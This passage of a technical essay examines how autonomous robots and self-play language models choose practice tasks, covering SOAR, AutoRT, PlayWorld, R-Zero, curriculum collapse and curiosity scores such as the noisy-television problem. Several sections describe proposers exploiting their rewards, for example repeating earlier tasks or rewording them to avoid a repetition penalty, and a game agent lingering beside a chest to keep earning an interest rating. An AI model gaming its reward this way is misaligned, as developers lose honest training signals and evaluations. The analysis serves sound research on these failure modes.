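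A mobile robot can sometimes avoid a reset by driving to a new scene instead of waiting for someone to tidy the old one. Ahn and colleagues found that their operators had to do fewer manual resets than usual as a result.

### SOAR

*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, an older system that includes most of these selection points. It ran on five robot arms for about 120 robot-hours in ten tabletop scenes, without scene resets. The researchers wrote the list of tasks for each scene because their vision-language model could not reliably judge what the robot could physically do. For example, the model might suggest opening a microwave that was out of reach. Eight scenes involved moving objects around, one involved a drawer and one a cloth.

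Before an attempt, SOAR converts each task into a yes-or-no question about the camera image, such as whether the green block is in the bowl. If the answer is no, "put the green block in the bowl" counts as feasible. After the attempt, the model answers the same question about the final image, and a yes counts as success. This only suits tasks whose result is visible in a single image, so it works for moving a block into a bowl but probably not for stirring a bowl of soup.

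SOAR then chooses the feasible task with the highest value of

√( log(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1) )

where *n* is the number of previous attempts at that task and *N* is the total for all the feasible tasks. *N* is the same for every candidate, so the rule simply selects the task with the fewest attempts. Success plays no part in the choice.

When two tasks undo each other, the robot may even practise the harder one more. Before autonomous practice, SOAR's policy put the green block in the bowl in 40% of tests and took it out in 20%. Suppose these were the only two tasks, the success check were accurate and failures left the block where it was. The robot would need an average of 2.5 attempts to put the block in and five to take it out. Two-thirds of its attempts would therefore go to the harder task, and its success counts on the two tasks would never differ by more than one.

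Successes were spread much less evenly across scenes. The scene with the green block produced 2,056, about 44% of the 4,680 successes, while a scene with a mushroom and a blue bowl produced only 46. Zhou and colleagues don't report how long the robots spent on each scene, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. There is also little sign that successes shifted toward moving objects. Scenes that involved moving objects made up 80% of the total and produced 84% of the successes, and the cloth scene came third with 523.

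Zhou and colleagues trained the policy only on attempts that the model classified as successful. Average success across the ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%, even though the classifications were often wrong. On 546 attempts that they labelled by hand, the model classified every success correctly, but only 63% of the attempts it classified as successful had succeeded. These figures and the reported accuracy of 78.87% imply that it passed about a third of the failures.

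SOAR tolerated these errors because it didn't train its policy on the instruction. It used a state the robot reached later in the attempt as the goal, so even a failed attempt was an accurate example of how to reach some state. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained another policy directly on the instructions. On six tasks, that policy averaged 32% success with data from the scene in question and 28% with data from all ten scenes. SOAR's policy improved from 58% to 65% with the extra data.

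### When successes determine the next tasks

Keeping only successes changes the training data once. If the successes also determine what the robot practises next, the effect compounds. Suppose two task families each start with half the proposals. The robot succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and each family's share of the next round's proposals equals its share of the last round's successes.

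Each round multiplies the ratio of easy to hard proposals by four, so after *k* rounds the easy family's share is

4^*k* / (4^*k* + 1)

That gives 80% after one round, 94.1% after two and 98.5% after three. Closer success rates slow the effect but don't eliminate it. With rates of 60% and 40%, the easier family holds 77% after three rounds and about 98% after ten.

The calculation assumes that success rates stay constant, the success check is accurate, rounds are large enough for luck to even out and neither family has a guaranteed minimum share. The robot might get better at the hard tasks, which would slow the process, but it would have little opportunity to improve. With 100 attempts per round, the hard family would get only one or two in the fourth round.

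A lenient success check also slows the narrowing, but it records more failures as successes. Suppose the check passes a third of all failures, as SOAR's roughly did, and that this rate is the same for both families. The easy family's pass rate becomes 87% and the hard family's 47%, so the easy family holds about 86% after three rounds instead of 98.5%. But 57% of the hard family's recorded successes would actually be failures, compared with 8% for the easy family. A check that tends to miss real successes on complicated tasks would instead speed up the narrowing.

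None of the systems described so far follows this rule exactly. AutoRT's proposer received no feedback, SOAR evened out attempts, and Tether and FIND favoured tasks with low success counts or rates. The illustration applies to a simpler design in which a developer retrains a proposer on the tasks that worked, or gives it past successes as examples to imitate.

### Wasted attempts and stronger executors

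Avoiding tasks that a robot can't do is reasonable. In AutoRT, RT-2 needed about 21 attempts per success, the script about five and the human operators 1.2. Someone was supervising the robots throughout, so running RT-2 less made sense if the aim was to collect successful episodes. An infeasible task is worse still, because more attempts will never produce a success. The Shanghai laboratory's *Physical AI* points out that failures can record slips and collisions that successful demonstrations leave out, but a method that imitates only successful attempts makes no use of them.

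Easy tasks can be useful too. Ahn and colleagues trained an earlier policy, RT-1, further on AutoRT's data and tested it on picking up objects from different heights. It succeeded in three of 24 trials, compared with none before. When they used only the teleoperated episodes, it succeeded in none. The numbers are very small, but the policy may have learned something from the repetitive scripted picks that it did not learn from the more varied human demonstrations.

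A better executor can produce usable data on a wider range of tasks, even with the same proposer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having SOAR's vision-language model give instructions to a policy trained directly on instructions. On a task from the original training data, 13.9% of that policy's attempts passed the success check, compared with 35.0% for SOAR's own policy. On an unfamiliar table with unfamiliar objects, the instruction-trained policy had no successes in two hours, so a training set made only from its successes would contain no data from that table, whatever tasks the proposer had suggested.

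Autonomous practice may not be the most efficient way to get a stronger executor. Mirchandani and colleagues tested several methods on seven simulated and real tasks, with more than 100 hours of autonomous collection. The robot's own data improved performance by around 10%, and collecting a few more human demonstrations was usually a better use of the same effort. Scripts can also be temporary. According to the survey *Physical AI*, QT-Opt switched from a scripted policy to a learned one when success reached 50%. AutoRT's learned policy, at 4.7%, was far below that. However, RT-2 dates from 2023, and newer systems such as PlayWorld use a VLA instead of a picking script, so AutoRT's 95% share of scripted picks is a poor guide to what current robots practise.

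## How repetition builds up over a long run

A robot's record of practice can become repetitive even if nothing about the proposer changes. AutoRT and PlayWorld give the model the current scene but no list of earlier tasks, so each proposal is effectively a new draw with the same odds. If the scene stays the same and the proposer suggests a particular task with probability *q*, the chance that this task has come up at least once in *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Adding up these chances over all the possible tasks gives the expected number of distinct ones:

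distinct tasks after *n* draws = Σ [1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*]

Suppose a scene allows 45 tasks. The proposer suggests each of five picking tasks 12% of the time and each of the other forty 1% of the time. After 50 draws, all five picking tasks have almost certainly come up, but each rarer task has only a 39.5% chance of having appeared. On average, the 50 draws produce about 21 distinct tasks (5 + 15.8), and about 30 of the draws are picking tasks.

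| Draws | Distinct tasks, out of 45 | Draws spent on the five picks | Chance that the next task is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 30 | 24% |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 15% |
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 5% |
| 500 | 45 | 300 | 0.3% |

The uneven odds explain only part of the shortfall. Even if all 45 tasks were equally likely, 50 draws would yield only about 30 different tasks, because some draws would repeat earlier ones. So chance accounts for about 15 of the 24 tasks missing after 50 draws, and the preference for picks accounts for the other 9 or so.

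Attempting a task once also gives the robot little practice. Each rarer task would come up ten times on average after about 1,000 draws, and by then the robot would have attempted each pick task about 120 times.

AutoRT differs slightly from this model because some of its requests were for ten tasks in one reply, so the language model could avoid repeating itself within the list. But the robot attempted only one of the ten, and the next request started afresh.

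### Giving the proposer its history

A proposer that could see every earlier task and never repeated one would cover all 45 tasks in 45 attempts. Prompts have limited room, though, so a developer might include only the most recent tasks. Suppose the proposer in the illustration never repeats any of its last ten tasks. Each of the five picks can then come up at most once in any eleven consecutive attempts, which limits them to 45% of attempts over a long run. With the odds above, they would make up about 35%, compared with 60% without a history.

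This is an improvement, but each pick still returns about every fourteen attempts. The list of recent tasks blocks a task only until it drops off the list, after which the model is as likely to propose it as before.

Old tasks can also return as paraphrases. Software that compares wording would count "pick up the cup", "lift the mug" and "grab the red cup" as three tasks, although the robot may do the same thing for all of them. A language model given the list of earlier tasks would probably identify some of these as the same, especially if instructed to avoid similar actions and not just identical sentences. However, it can't identify a repeat if the earlier task is no longer on the list.

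Sampling from a larger record is one alternative to using a short list. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that writes optimisation problems, such as scheduling or production planning. Each prompt contains a changing sample of reference problems, which is meant to stop the model from settling on one structure, such as three constraints, or one setting, such as manufacturing.

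However, Yu and colleagues found that example instructions pulled new queries towards the examples, even when overall variety increased. The same list of past tasks could therefore widen or narrow the next proposals, depending on whether the prompt presents them as tasks to avoid or examples to follow. This matters for robot systems whose proposers read a library of successful skills, such as the one by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, because the library serves as a set of examples as well as a record.

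### PlayWorld's eight-hour sessions

PlayWorld is a current robot system without such a history. It ran unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, and Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of play in total. They used three sets of objects: a bowl, a carrot and a toy polar bear; a block and a cube; and a towel.

Before each attempt, the vision-language model receives the current camera images. Under the prompt printed in the paper, the model first checks whether any object has left a taped square on the table. If so, it must tell the robot to move the object back towards the centre. Otherwise the model invents a short task. The prompt suggests four patterns: put one object on another, remove one from another, put one near another, or pick one up and put it onto another. It also suggests changing the verbs and nouns, for example from "put" to "move" or from "block" to "object".

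With only three objects, repetition is unavoidable. The bowl, carrot and bear can fill each pattern in six ways, even counting silly ones such as putting the bowl on the carrot. That makes 24 instructions but only 18 different tasks, because the fourth pattern describes the same result as the first. At an assumed rate of one attempt a minute, an eight-hour session would contain 480 attempts, or about 27 per task. New verbs and colours would lengthen the list of instructions without adding any objects.

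Yin and colleagues report that very similar transitions dominate their data, alongside a long tail of rare and varied ones. A transition is a short step in the recording, made up of what the cameras showed, what the robot did and what the cameras showed next. In much of the common data, the arm is moving through empty space or holding an object steadily. Almost every task involves some of this, so even a robot with a perfectly varied list of tasks would record a lot of it. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of repeated tasks than it seems. However, Yin and colleagues also list redundant trajectories as a limitation of their data collection, and suggest that future systems should seek out underrepresented interactions.

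They dealt with the imbalance after collection. They were using the data to train a world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after a given action, so they could choose how often to train on each kind of transition. They sorted the transitions into five groups by how far their images were from those in successful human demonstrations. Over the course of training, the closest group's share of the samples fell from 50% to 10%, while the furthest group's rose from 5% to 25%.

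The effect on predictions was mixed. Visual error fell from 0.076 to 0.072 for collisions but rose slightly for missed grasps, from 0.064 to 0.066. More robot play still improved the model despite the redundant data, at least up to 30 hours. When Yin and colleagues increased the play from 6 to 30 hours without changing the sampling, the error fell from 0.078 to 0.072 for slipping objects and from 0.082 to 0.071 for successful actions.

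### Different words, different contacts

Changing the wording of a command can change what the robot physically does. PlayWorld's executor is π0.5, a VLA that usually carries out familiar commands such as "put the carrot in the white bowl". Its motion depends on the words as well as the images, so an unusual command such as "slide the carrot near the beige container" can lead it to approach from a different angle, close the gripper too early or push the carrot instead of lifting it. Yin and colleagues deliberately use this sensitivity to add variety.

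The effects of one attempt also carry over to the next. If a carrot slips and rolls against a bowl, the next attempt starts from an arrangement that nobody set up, and the same command may produce a new kind of contact.

To compare robot play with human-collected data, Yin and colleagues plotted the camera images by similarity and had a person label the events in the corresponding clips. Robot play covered a broader area of the plot and included missed grasps, collisions and slips, while most of the human data showed successful actions. A world model trained on six hours of robot play predicted missed grasps better than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, with errors of 0.066 and 0.080. Their errors for successful actions were almost the same, at 0.082 and 0.084.

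These comparisons are between robots and people, so they don't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of changing object positions and an imperfect policy. Rewording may add much variety only because the policy is imperfect. A VLA that understood "put", "move" and "place" equally well would respond to all three with much the same motion. The policies that Qi and colleagues tested in simulation already had a related problem, as they often repeated the motion they had learned for an object when the verb changed.

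The variety is also useful for training a world model, which needs to learn what happens when a grasp fails. But varied failures, such as different ways of dropping a carrot, may not help a policy that learns by imitating successes.

### Proposers that learn from rewards

So far, the proposer's odds of choosing each task have been fixed, but training can change them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so a proposer that finds one kind of task that scores well will propose it more often, collect more rewards for it and shift further towards it. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, training cut the odds of each rarer task from 1% to 0.25% and the more common tasks made up the difference. Fifty draws would then yield about 10 distinct tasks instead of 21.

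Reviews of the field now recognise this risk. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list curriculum collapse among the dangers of letting models generate their own training experience. They warn that the learning model, the model that proposes tasks and the evaluator can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls. Yu and colleagues add that a proposer drawing on its own most likely outputs tends to favour clean, familiar tasks. Later in training, it may keep proposing tasks that the learning model has mastered and can learn little from.

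The measurements behind these warnings come from language models that write and solve problems in mathematics or code. None of them involved a robot.

#### R-Zero and mathematics problems

The most closely examined system is R-Zero. It starts with two copies of a language model and trains one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them. The solver answers each problem several times, and *s* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

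min(*s*, 1 − *s*) − λ × (size of the problem's cluster / size of the batch)

The first part is highest when half the answers agree, which suggests that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. Its maximum is 0.5. The second part is a penalty for repetition, scaled by λ. Software groups problems with similar wording, so if four problems in a batch of sixteen are near-copies and λ is 1, each loses 0.25.

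*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while repetition rose. The penalty compares only problems in the same batch, so the proposer can bring back an old problem in a later batch without being penalized, just as a robot's proposer can repeat a task that has dropped off its list. The penalty also compares wording, so it can miss problems that are worded differently but need the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels.

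To measure repetition across the run, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older language model, compare each new problem with the three most similar earlier ones. The share of new problems it classified as equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

Some of that increase would probably have happened without any narrowing. The record grows with every round, so even a proposer whose odds of choosing each task stay fixed becomes more likely to repeat an earlier one. In the illustration with 45 tasks, the chance of a repeat rises from 76% after 50 draws to 85% after 100. But the increase in R-Zero was not inevitable. The record in Li and colleagues' own system grew too, and its share of repeats fell, though only from 59% to 53%. That system penalised similarity to all earlier problems and compared the steps of the solution instead of the wording.

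Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trained a similar system for five rounds and found that most of the narrowing happened between the first and second. The problems also became easier. Between those rounds, the average share of matching answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Problems above 0.7 earned no reward, so the proposer was failing even by the standard it was trained on. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's problems fell in the target range of 0.3 to 0.7.

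Two common measures of variety barely changed during this time: how many words the problems shared, and the share of problems that were clearly different from those in earlier rounds. A developer who watched only these measures would have had no warning. Waiting until the third round to intervene would have been too late to prevent most of the collapse.

#### How much the lost variety costs

The effect on the solver varied with model size. In Li and colleagues' tests, R-Zero's smaller solver averaged 49.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds but only 42.9 after five, almost the same as the 42.6 it scored before training. The larger solver fell from 54.7 to 53.1 but stayed well above its starting score of 49.2.

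Repetition may not be the only reason for the decline. Dineen and colleagues found that the proposer supplied correct answers for 56% to 81% of problems in the first round, depending on the setup, and for about 32% to 39% in the last. This drop happened with and without their method for preserving variety. A solver could therefore also get worse by learning from wrong answers.

Li and colleagues tested the role of repetition more directly by removing parts of their system. The smaller model scored 52.6 with the full system, 49.6 without the memory of earlier problems, and 50.5 without the comparison of solution steps. Removing the memory also removed a procedure for retraining on old problems, which accounts for part of that drop.

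To test the problems apart from the rest of the training loop, Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the smaller model on final-round problems whose answers another model had confirmed. The model averaged 30.1 on seven benchmarks before training, 38.2 after training on the narrow set and 41.3 after training on a more varied one. The narrow set therefore produced about 70% of the gain that the varied set did.

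The more varied set came from randomly blocking a quarter of the proposer's vocabulary, with a new selection for each batch. Blocking didn't always help. The smaller model averaged 36.5 on six benchmarks when the same setting was used throughout training, compared with 38.3 without blocking.

#### Absolute Zero and code

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model both proposes and solves coding tasks, and the system checks the tasks by running code. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports on further training with this method, including changes in the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell during training, but it stayed higher when the researchers stopped updating the model as a proposer.

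This suggests that training the proposer adds to the narrowing. But if one model both proposes and solves tasks, its proposals might become more predictable even if they earn no reward, because training it to solve tasks can lower its entropy. When Dineen and colleagues trained a model only to solve school mathematics problems, its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 in 100 training steps.

Entropy measures task variety only indirectly, since a model can describe one task in many ways or many tasks in a similar style. In the Absolute Zero experiments, the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's and its tasks became harder over time, whereas the tasks in Dineen and colleagues' experiment became easier. A trained proposer can evidently lose variety without its tasks becoming trivial.

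#### From text to robots

A robot's proposer could exploit the same kind of reward. If the penalty for repetition depended on wording, "lift the cup" and "raise the mug" would both earn the full reward. If the penalty covered only the current batch, the proposer could repeat tasks from earlier batches without losing any reward.

The speed of the collapse is much less likely to carry over to robots. Dineen and colleagues' percentages imply about 8,000 problems per round. Testing 8,000 robot tasks ten times each would take 80,000 attempts, more than AutoRT's 53 robots made in seven months. Developers would have to train a robot's proposer on far fewer results, which might slow the collapse or make the proposer more likely to fixate on a few lucky successes. The physical scene could also provide variety that a mathematics proposer doesn't have, because each attempt may leave the objects somewhere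 new.

### AutoRT's 6,650 instructions

AutoRT seems to contradict the idea that long runs become repetitive. Its robots received more than 6,650 different instructions, and its proposals were further apart in meaning than tasks written by people:

| Source of tasks | Average distance between instructions |
|---|---|
| Language Table, written by people | 0.988 |
| BC-Z, written by people | 1.070 |
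| RT-1, written by people | 1.073 |
| AutoRT with PaLI describing the scene | 1.100 |
| AutoRT with FlexCap describing the scene | 1.137 |

This is good evidence that a language model given varied scenes can produce more varied instructions than researchers wrote for those earlier projects, but much weaker evidence about what the robots did.

The number of distinct instructions grows with the length of the run. In the illustration, the proposer produces 21 distinct tasks in 50 draws and 40 in 200, although its habits don't change and five tasks still take up 60% of the draws. AutoRT's 77,000 episodes gave rare instructions many chances to appear. Its rooms and objects also changed, so the model could produce a new instruction by applying the same verb to a new object.

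At least 2,650 of AutoRT's 6,650 different instructions, or about two-fifths, must have been of this kind. People and RT-2 carried out 3,996 episodes between them, so even if every one of those had a different instruction, the remaining instructions must have come from the picking script. The robot was not practising 2,650 different skills, although the objects did vary in shape and position, which matters for learning to grasp.

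The average distance can also be fairly high when a robot has only a few different tasks. On the scale that Ahn and colleagues use, two instructions with unrelated meanings are about √2, or 1.414, apart, which is also the highest average a large collection can reach. If a robot received only five unrelated instructions, in equal numbers, the average distance over all pairs of attempts would be 1.414 × 4/5, or about 1.131, which is between AutoRT's two scores.

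AutoRT's scores also don't cover the seven-month run. Ahn and colleagues had each of the two vision-language models describe 70 randomly chosen scenes, then measured the tasks that remained after filtering. These scores can't show whether the proposals became more repetitive over time or how often the robots attempted each one. The sample tasks printed for the two models come from the teleoperation prompt, which allowed the most freedom. If the scored tasks also came from that prompt, the scores are weak evidence about the script's prompt, which supplied about 95% of the episodes.

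The distance between two sentences' vectors also doesn't measure how different the motions are. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" probably have similar vectors, although the arm moves in opposite directions.

Ahn and colleagues also measured visual variety separately, which reflects the physical events more closely, and AutoRT's data again scored higher than RT-1's. They attribute this to AutoRT's more varied environments. However, the measure uses only the first and last images of an episode, so an episode in which a robot picks up a cup cleanly can score much the same as one in which it drops the cup twice before lifting it.

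## What novelty, surprise and learning-progress scores reward

To stop a robot from repeating itself, designers often add a score that ranks unfamiliar or informative tasks above routine ones. A task proposer can use the score to choose among candidate tasks. In reinforcement learning, the score can also serve as a reward for an agent, a program that learns which actions to take. Most of these scores measure how rarely the robot has tried something, how badly it predicted the result, how uncertain it is about the result, or how fast it is improving. Most evidence on how well they work comes from games and simulations.

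### Count bonuses

A count bonus needs only a record of past attempts. A common version, for a task that the robot has attempted *n* times, is

1 / √(*n* + 1)

The bonus falls from 1 for a new task to 0.5 after three attempts and 0.1 after 99. SOAR's rule of choosing the task with the fewest attempts works similarly.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues use this formula in their current system of language-model agents, but count attempts for each pairing of an object with a skill. A task's novelty is the average bonus over its pairings. If a robot has pushed a cup eight times and never a bowl, a task that involves pushing both objects has a novelty of (1/3 + 1)/2, or about 0.67. Rewording a task doesn't raise its novelty, as long as the software recognises that it involves the same object and skill. However, an old skill earns the full bonus again whenever it is paired with a new object.

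Counting is harder with camera images, because a robot almost never receives the same image twice. Designers can instead measure the distance from a new image to the nearest earlier one, or to clusters of earlier images, as in AutoRT. Counts and distances don't measure whether the robot can learn anything, so an impossible task has a high bonus until the robot has failed at it many times.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

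Another kind of score rewards surprise. It measures how far a world model's prediction was from what happened:

prediction error = ‖predicted result − actual result‖²

The model usually predicts a compact numerical summary of the image, because small, irrelevant details can account for most of the error when it predicts raw pixels. The error tends to be large in unfamiliar situations and to shrink as the model learns from them, which encourages the agent to move on.

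A reward for surprise fails when the result is random. If an agent faces a television showing static, practice will not help it predict the next picture, so the reward never runs out. Researchers have known about this noisy-television problem since the early 1990s.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They used a virtual maze of nine rooms, with a single reward at the goal, in the room furthest from the start. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without that extra reward never found it. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

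The agent therefore lost a lot of time to the television but did not always get stuck there. Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in the video games they tested, so they built an environment to produce it. They warn that it can also occur in environments that aren't random. A model that is too simple or lacks relevant information will also keep making errors. For example, a robot that can't see inside a closed drawer may be unable to predict what the drawer contains.

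### Separating noise from novelty

One early remedy, from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), is to predict only changes that the agent could have caused or that affect it. This excludes a television playing in the background but not one the agent controls, and the method was one of those that slowed down in the maze. It also doesn't exclude much of the randomness a robot meets, because the robot itself causes it by dropping the cloth or tipping out the dice.

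*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes a novelty bonus without predicting the future. A network with fixed random weights converts each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The second network's error, which is larger on images unlike those it has trained on, serves as the bonus. The right answer for a given image never changes, so randomness in what happens next no longer creates a permanent error. In Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult video game, the best agent trained on both this bonus and the game's score often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

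But every frame of static is a new image. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this case by placing an agent in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each kept a fixed pattern, and the other half displayed a new random pattern on every visit. A world model had to learn each cell's pattern. The table gives its average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

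| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the pattern | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

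Random network distillation did well when given the agent's position as input and badly when given the pattern. A robot that relies on cameras is closer to the pattern case. Four of the scores did worse than random movement, although Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement is hard to beat in a grid without walls.

The best result came from their own method, which uses

score = current error − error expected to remain after training

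A second network estimates the remaining error from the mistakes the world model still makes just after each update. Where a pattern is random, the world model's error soon matches this estimate and the score falls to about zero. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. This result comes from one toy grid in which each cell was either fully predictable or fully random, whereas a robot's camera image usually contains a mixture of predictable and random detail.

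Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, had already tried something similar. Their network predicted both the next image and how noisy it would be, and they subtracted the predicted noise from the prediction error. This let agents explore a set of simulated rooms despite a television they could control. The method worked less well in MountainCar, a simulated driving task, where Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. The agent's coverage dropped from 33% to 13% when they added an action that produced random readings. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

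### Information gain and model disagreement

A score can also reward what the robot could still find out. Information gain measures how far new data change a model's beliefs:

information gain = KL( *p*(θ | *D*) ‖ *p*(θ) )

Here θ is the model's parameters, *p*(θ) is the probability distribution over them before the model receives the data *D*, and *p*(θ | *D*) is the distribution afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. To choose a task before trying it, the robot needs the expected information gain, which is this divergence averaged over the results it might get.

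Suppose a robot thinks a drawer is equally likely to be locked or just stiff, and one hard pull would show which. The expected information gain from the pull is one bit. Tossing a coin that the robot already knows is fair has an expected gain of zero, even though the result is unpredictable.

Calculating this exactly requires a probability for every possible setting of the model, which is too expensive for camera images. A common substitute is to train several models and compare their predictions:

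disagreement = variance of the models' predictions

Disagreement between models fades on a random task as they see more data, but prediction error remains. Suppose each model has seen its own *n* tosses of a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, and predicts the average. The variance between the predictions is 0.25/*n*, which is 0.05 after five tosses and 0.007 after 35, while the average squared prediction error never falls below 0.25. A random task can still look informative at first, before the disagreement fades. In MountainCar, the agent that used disagreement covered 91% of the bins without noise and 61% with noise. Training several models also takes more computation.

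### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in error or competence between two windows of attempts:

progress = error in the earlier window − error in the recent window

or

progress = success rate in the recent window − success rate in the earlier window

A television showing static produces large errors in both windows, so the difference is about zero. The difference is also about zero for a task the robot has mastered or can't do at all.

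Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in 1991 to address the problem of random outcomes. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner brought the idea to robots in 2007 with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which rewards a robot for improving its predictions rather than for making large errors. Later work in developmental robotics applied the idea to goals, so robots practised those they were getting better at reaching. Zhang, Ge and colleagues note that these earlier systems explored a fixed set of movements, goals or features, whereas a language model can generate new goals in words.

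Hou and colleagues found that learning progress performed best with noise in their MountainCar test. Their method trains a second network to estimate the world model's error before its latest update, then subtracts the current error from that estimate. Adding noise reduced coverage only from 77% to 67%. Disagreement reached 61% with noise, but the difference between the two methods is uncertain because the results varied widely across only five runs. Without noise, disagreement was well ahead.

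In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, by contrast, learning progress did worse than random movement. Their way of measuring it probably explains much of this difference. They compared the model's error on a single pattern just before and just after training on it, which is a very noisy measure. Training on a random pattern can also reduce the error on that pattern without making the next one easier to predict. Hou and colleagues average the earlier errors instead, and they prove that a single comparison can be negative even when the model has gained information. Bhaskara and Wang did not test the averaged version.

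### The four scores on four tasks

The histories in the following table are made up for illustration. The robot has mastered picking up a cup, is learning to open a stiff drawer, can't lift a heavy toolbox, and tosses a two-coloured token that lands red side up half the time. Prediction error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning progress is the change in success rate between the last two sets of ten attempts.

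| Task | Attempts | Successes in last two sets of ten | Count bonus | Prediction error | Disagreement | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 399 | 10, then 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Open the drawer | 63 | 3, then 5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Lift the toolbox | 24 | 0, then 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Toss the token | 35 | 5, then 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
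| **Task selected** | | | Toolbox | Token | Drawer | Drawer |

With the count bonus, the robot would spend its next 67 attempts on the toolbox and the token before the drawer's bonus caught up. With prediction error, it would stay at the token indefinitely and ignore the toolbox, because a toolbox that never moves is easy to predict. With disagreement or learning progress, it would choose the drawer, but only if the estimates are good.

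With ten attempts per window, estimates of learning progress are unreliable. The robot's chance of success at the token never changes, but luck alone would produce an apparent gain of at least 0.2 in about a quarter of comparisons, enough to match the drawer's gain. Windows of 100 attempts would reduce that share to less than 1%, but the robot would then need 200 attempts at each task before it had an estimate. At one attempt a minute, that would take more than three hours per task, and the robot might have mastered the drawer by then.

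Some designers use the absolute size of the change, so that a falling success rate also counts. The argument for this is that renewed practice may help when a skill has deteriorated (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026, *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*). If successes at picking up the cup fell from ten to six, the absolute change would be 0.4, twice the drawer's score. This higher score would be useful if training on drawers had made the robot worse at grasping, but not if the gripper had worn out or the object had changed shape, as Mirchandani and colleagues' oven mitt did. Using absolute change also doubles the effect of luck, since the token would now reach 0.2 in about half of comparisons.

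A more basic problem is that learning progress is zero for every task at which the robot has never succeeded. A jar lid that it could learn to unscrew with a little practice would have the same score as the toolbox. Pappalardo and colleagues tried to separate such cases by asking a language model, before training began, which skills a learner would need before it could make progress on each task. They also asked which tasks would help with others, and used the priority

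progress × (importance + α × expected benefit to other tasks)

where α sets the weight of the indirect benefits, such as the help that practice at grasping gives with pouring.

In tests on 256 goals in Craftax, a simulated survival game, the method helped most when the aim was to learn one particular target task. Across all the goals, the gains were modest for a learner limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours. The method counts only helpful effects between tasks, so it can't account for cases where practising one task makes the learner forget another.

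### Interestingness in SENSEI

A robot can keep finding new ways to wave its arm without learning anything useful. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a vision-language model to judge what is interesting. The method begins with exploration driven by disagreement. GPT-4 then compares pairs of images from that exploration and chooses the more interesting one in each pair. A smaller network learns from these choices to rate any image.

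When the agent explores again, its world model learns to predict the ratings, so the agent can also evaluate situations it has only imagined. Its score is

score = interest + β × disagreement

The weight β is low in dull situations and rises once the interest rating passes a threshold. The agent therefore goes to something interesting, such as a key, and then tries new actions there.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons and loose objects. With disagreement alone, the arm mostly stretched. With random network distillation, it mostly moved around the middle of the desk and hit the buttons. With SENSEI, it interacted more with most of the objects. Each method was run only three times, but a task proposer needs to produce the same kind of difference in behaviour. The results were similar when the vision-language model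 wrote its own description of the scene instead of receiving one from a person.

Rewarding an agent for what a model rates as interesting can also cause repetition if that rating is used alone. In a dungeon game, an agent without the disagreement term often carried a key to a chest and then stayed beside it, because opening the chest would have ended the episode, while standing there with the key kept earning a high rating.

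The ratings also depend on the images that GPT-4 receives. Sancaktar and colleagues had to add a second camera angle for the comparisons because objects hid one another. They also found that SENSEI partly reinforced the trends in its initial exploration. If vision-language models share the bias toward familiar text, they might also rate familiar household actions as more interesting than unusual but useful ones.

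### No term for harm

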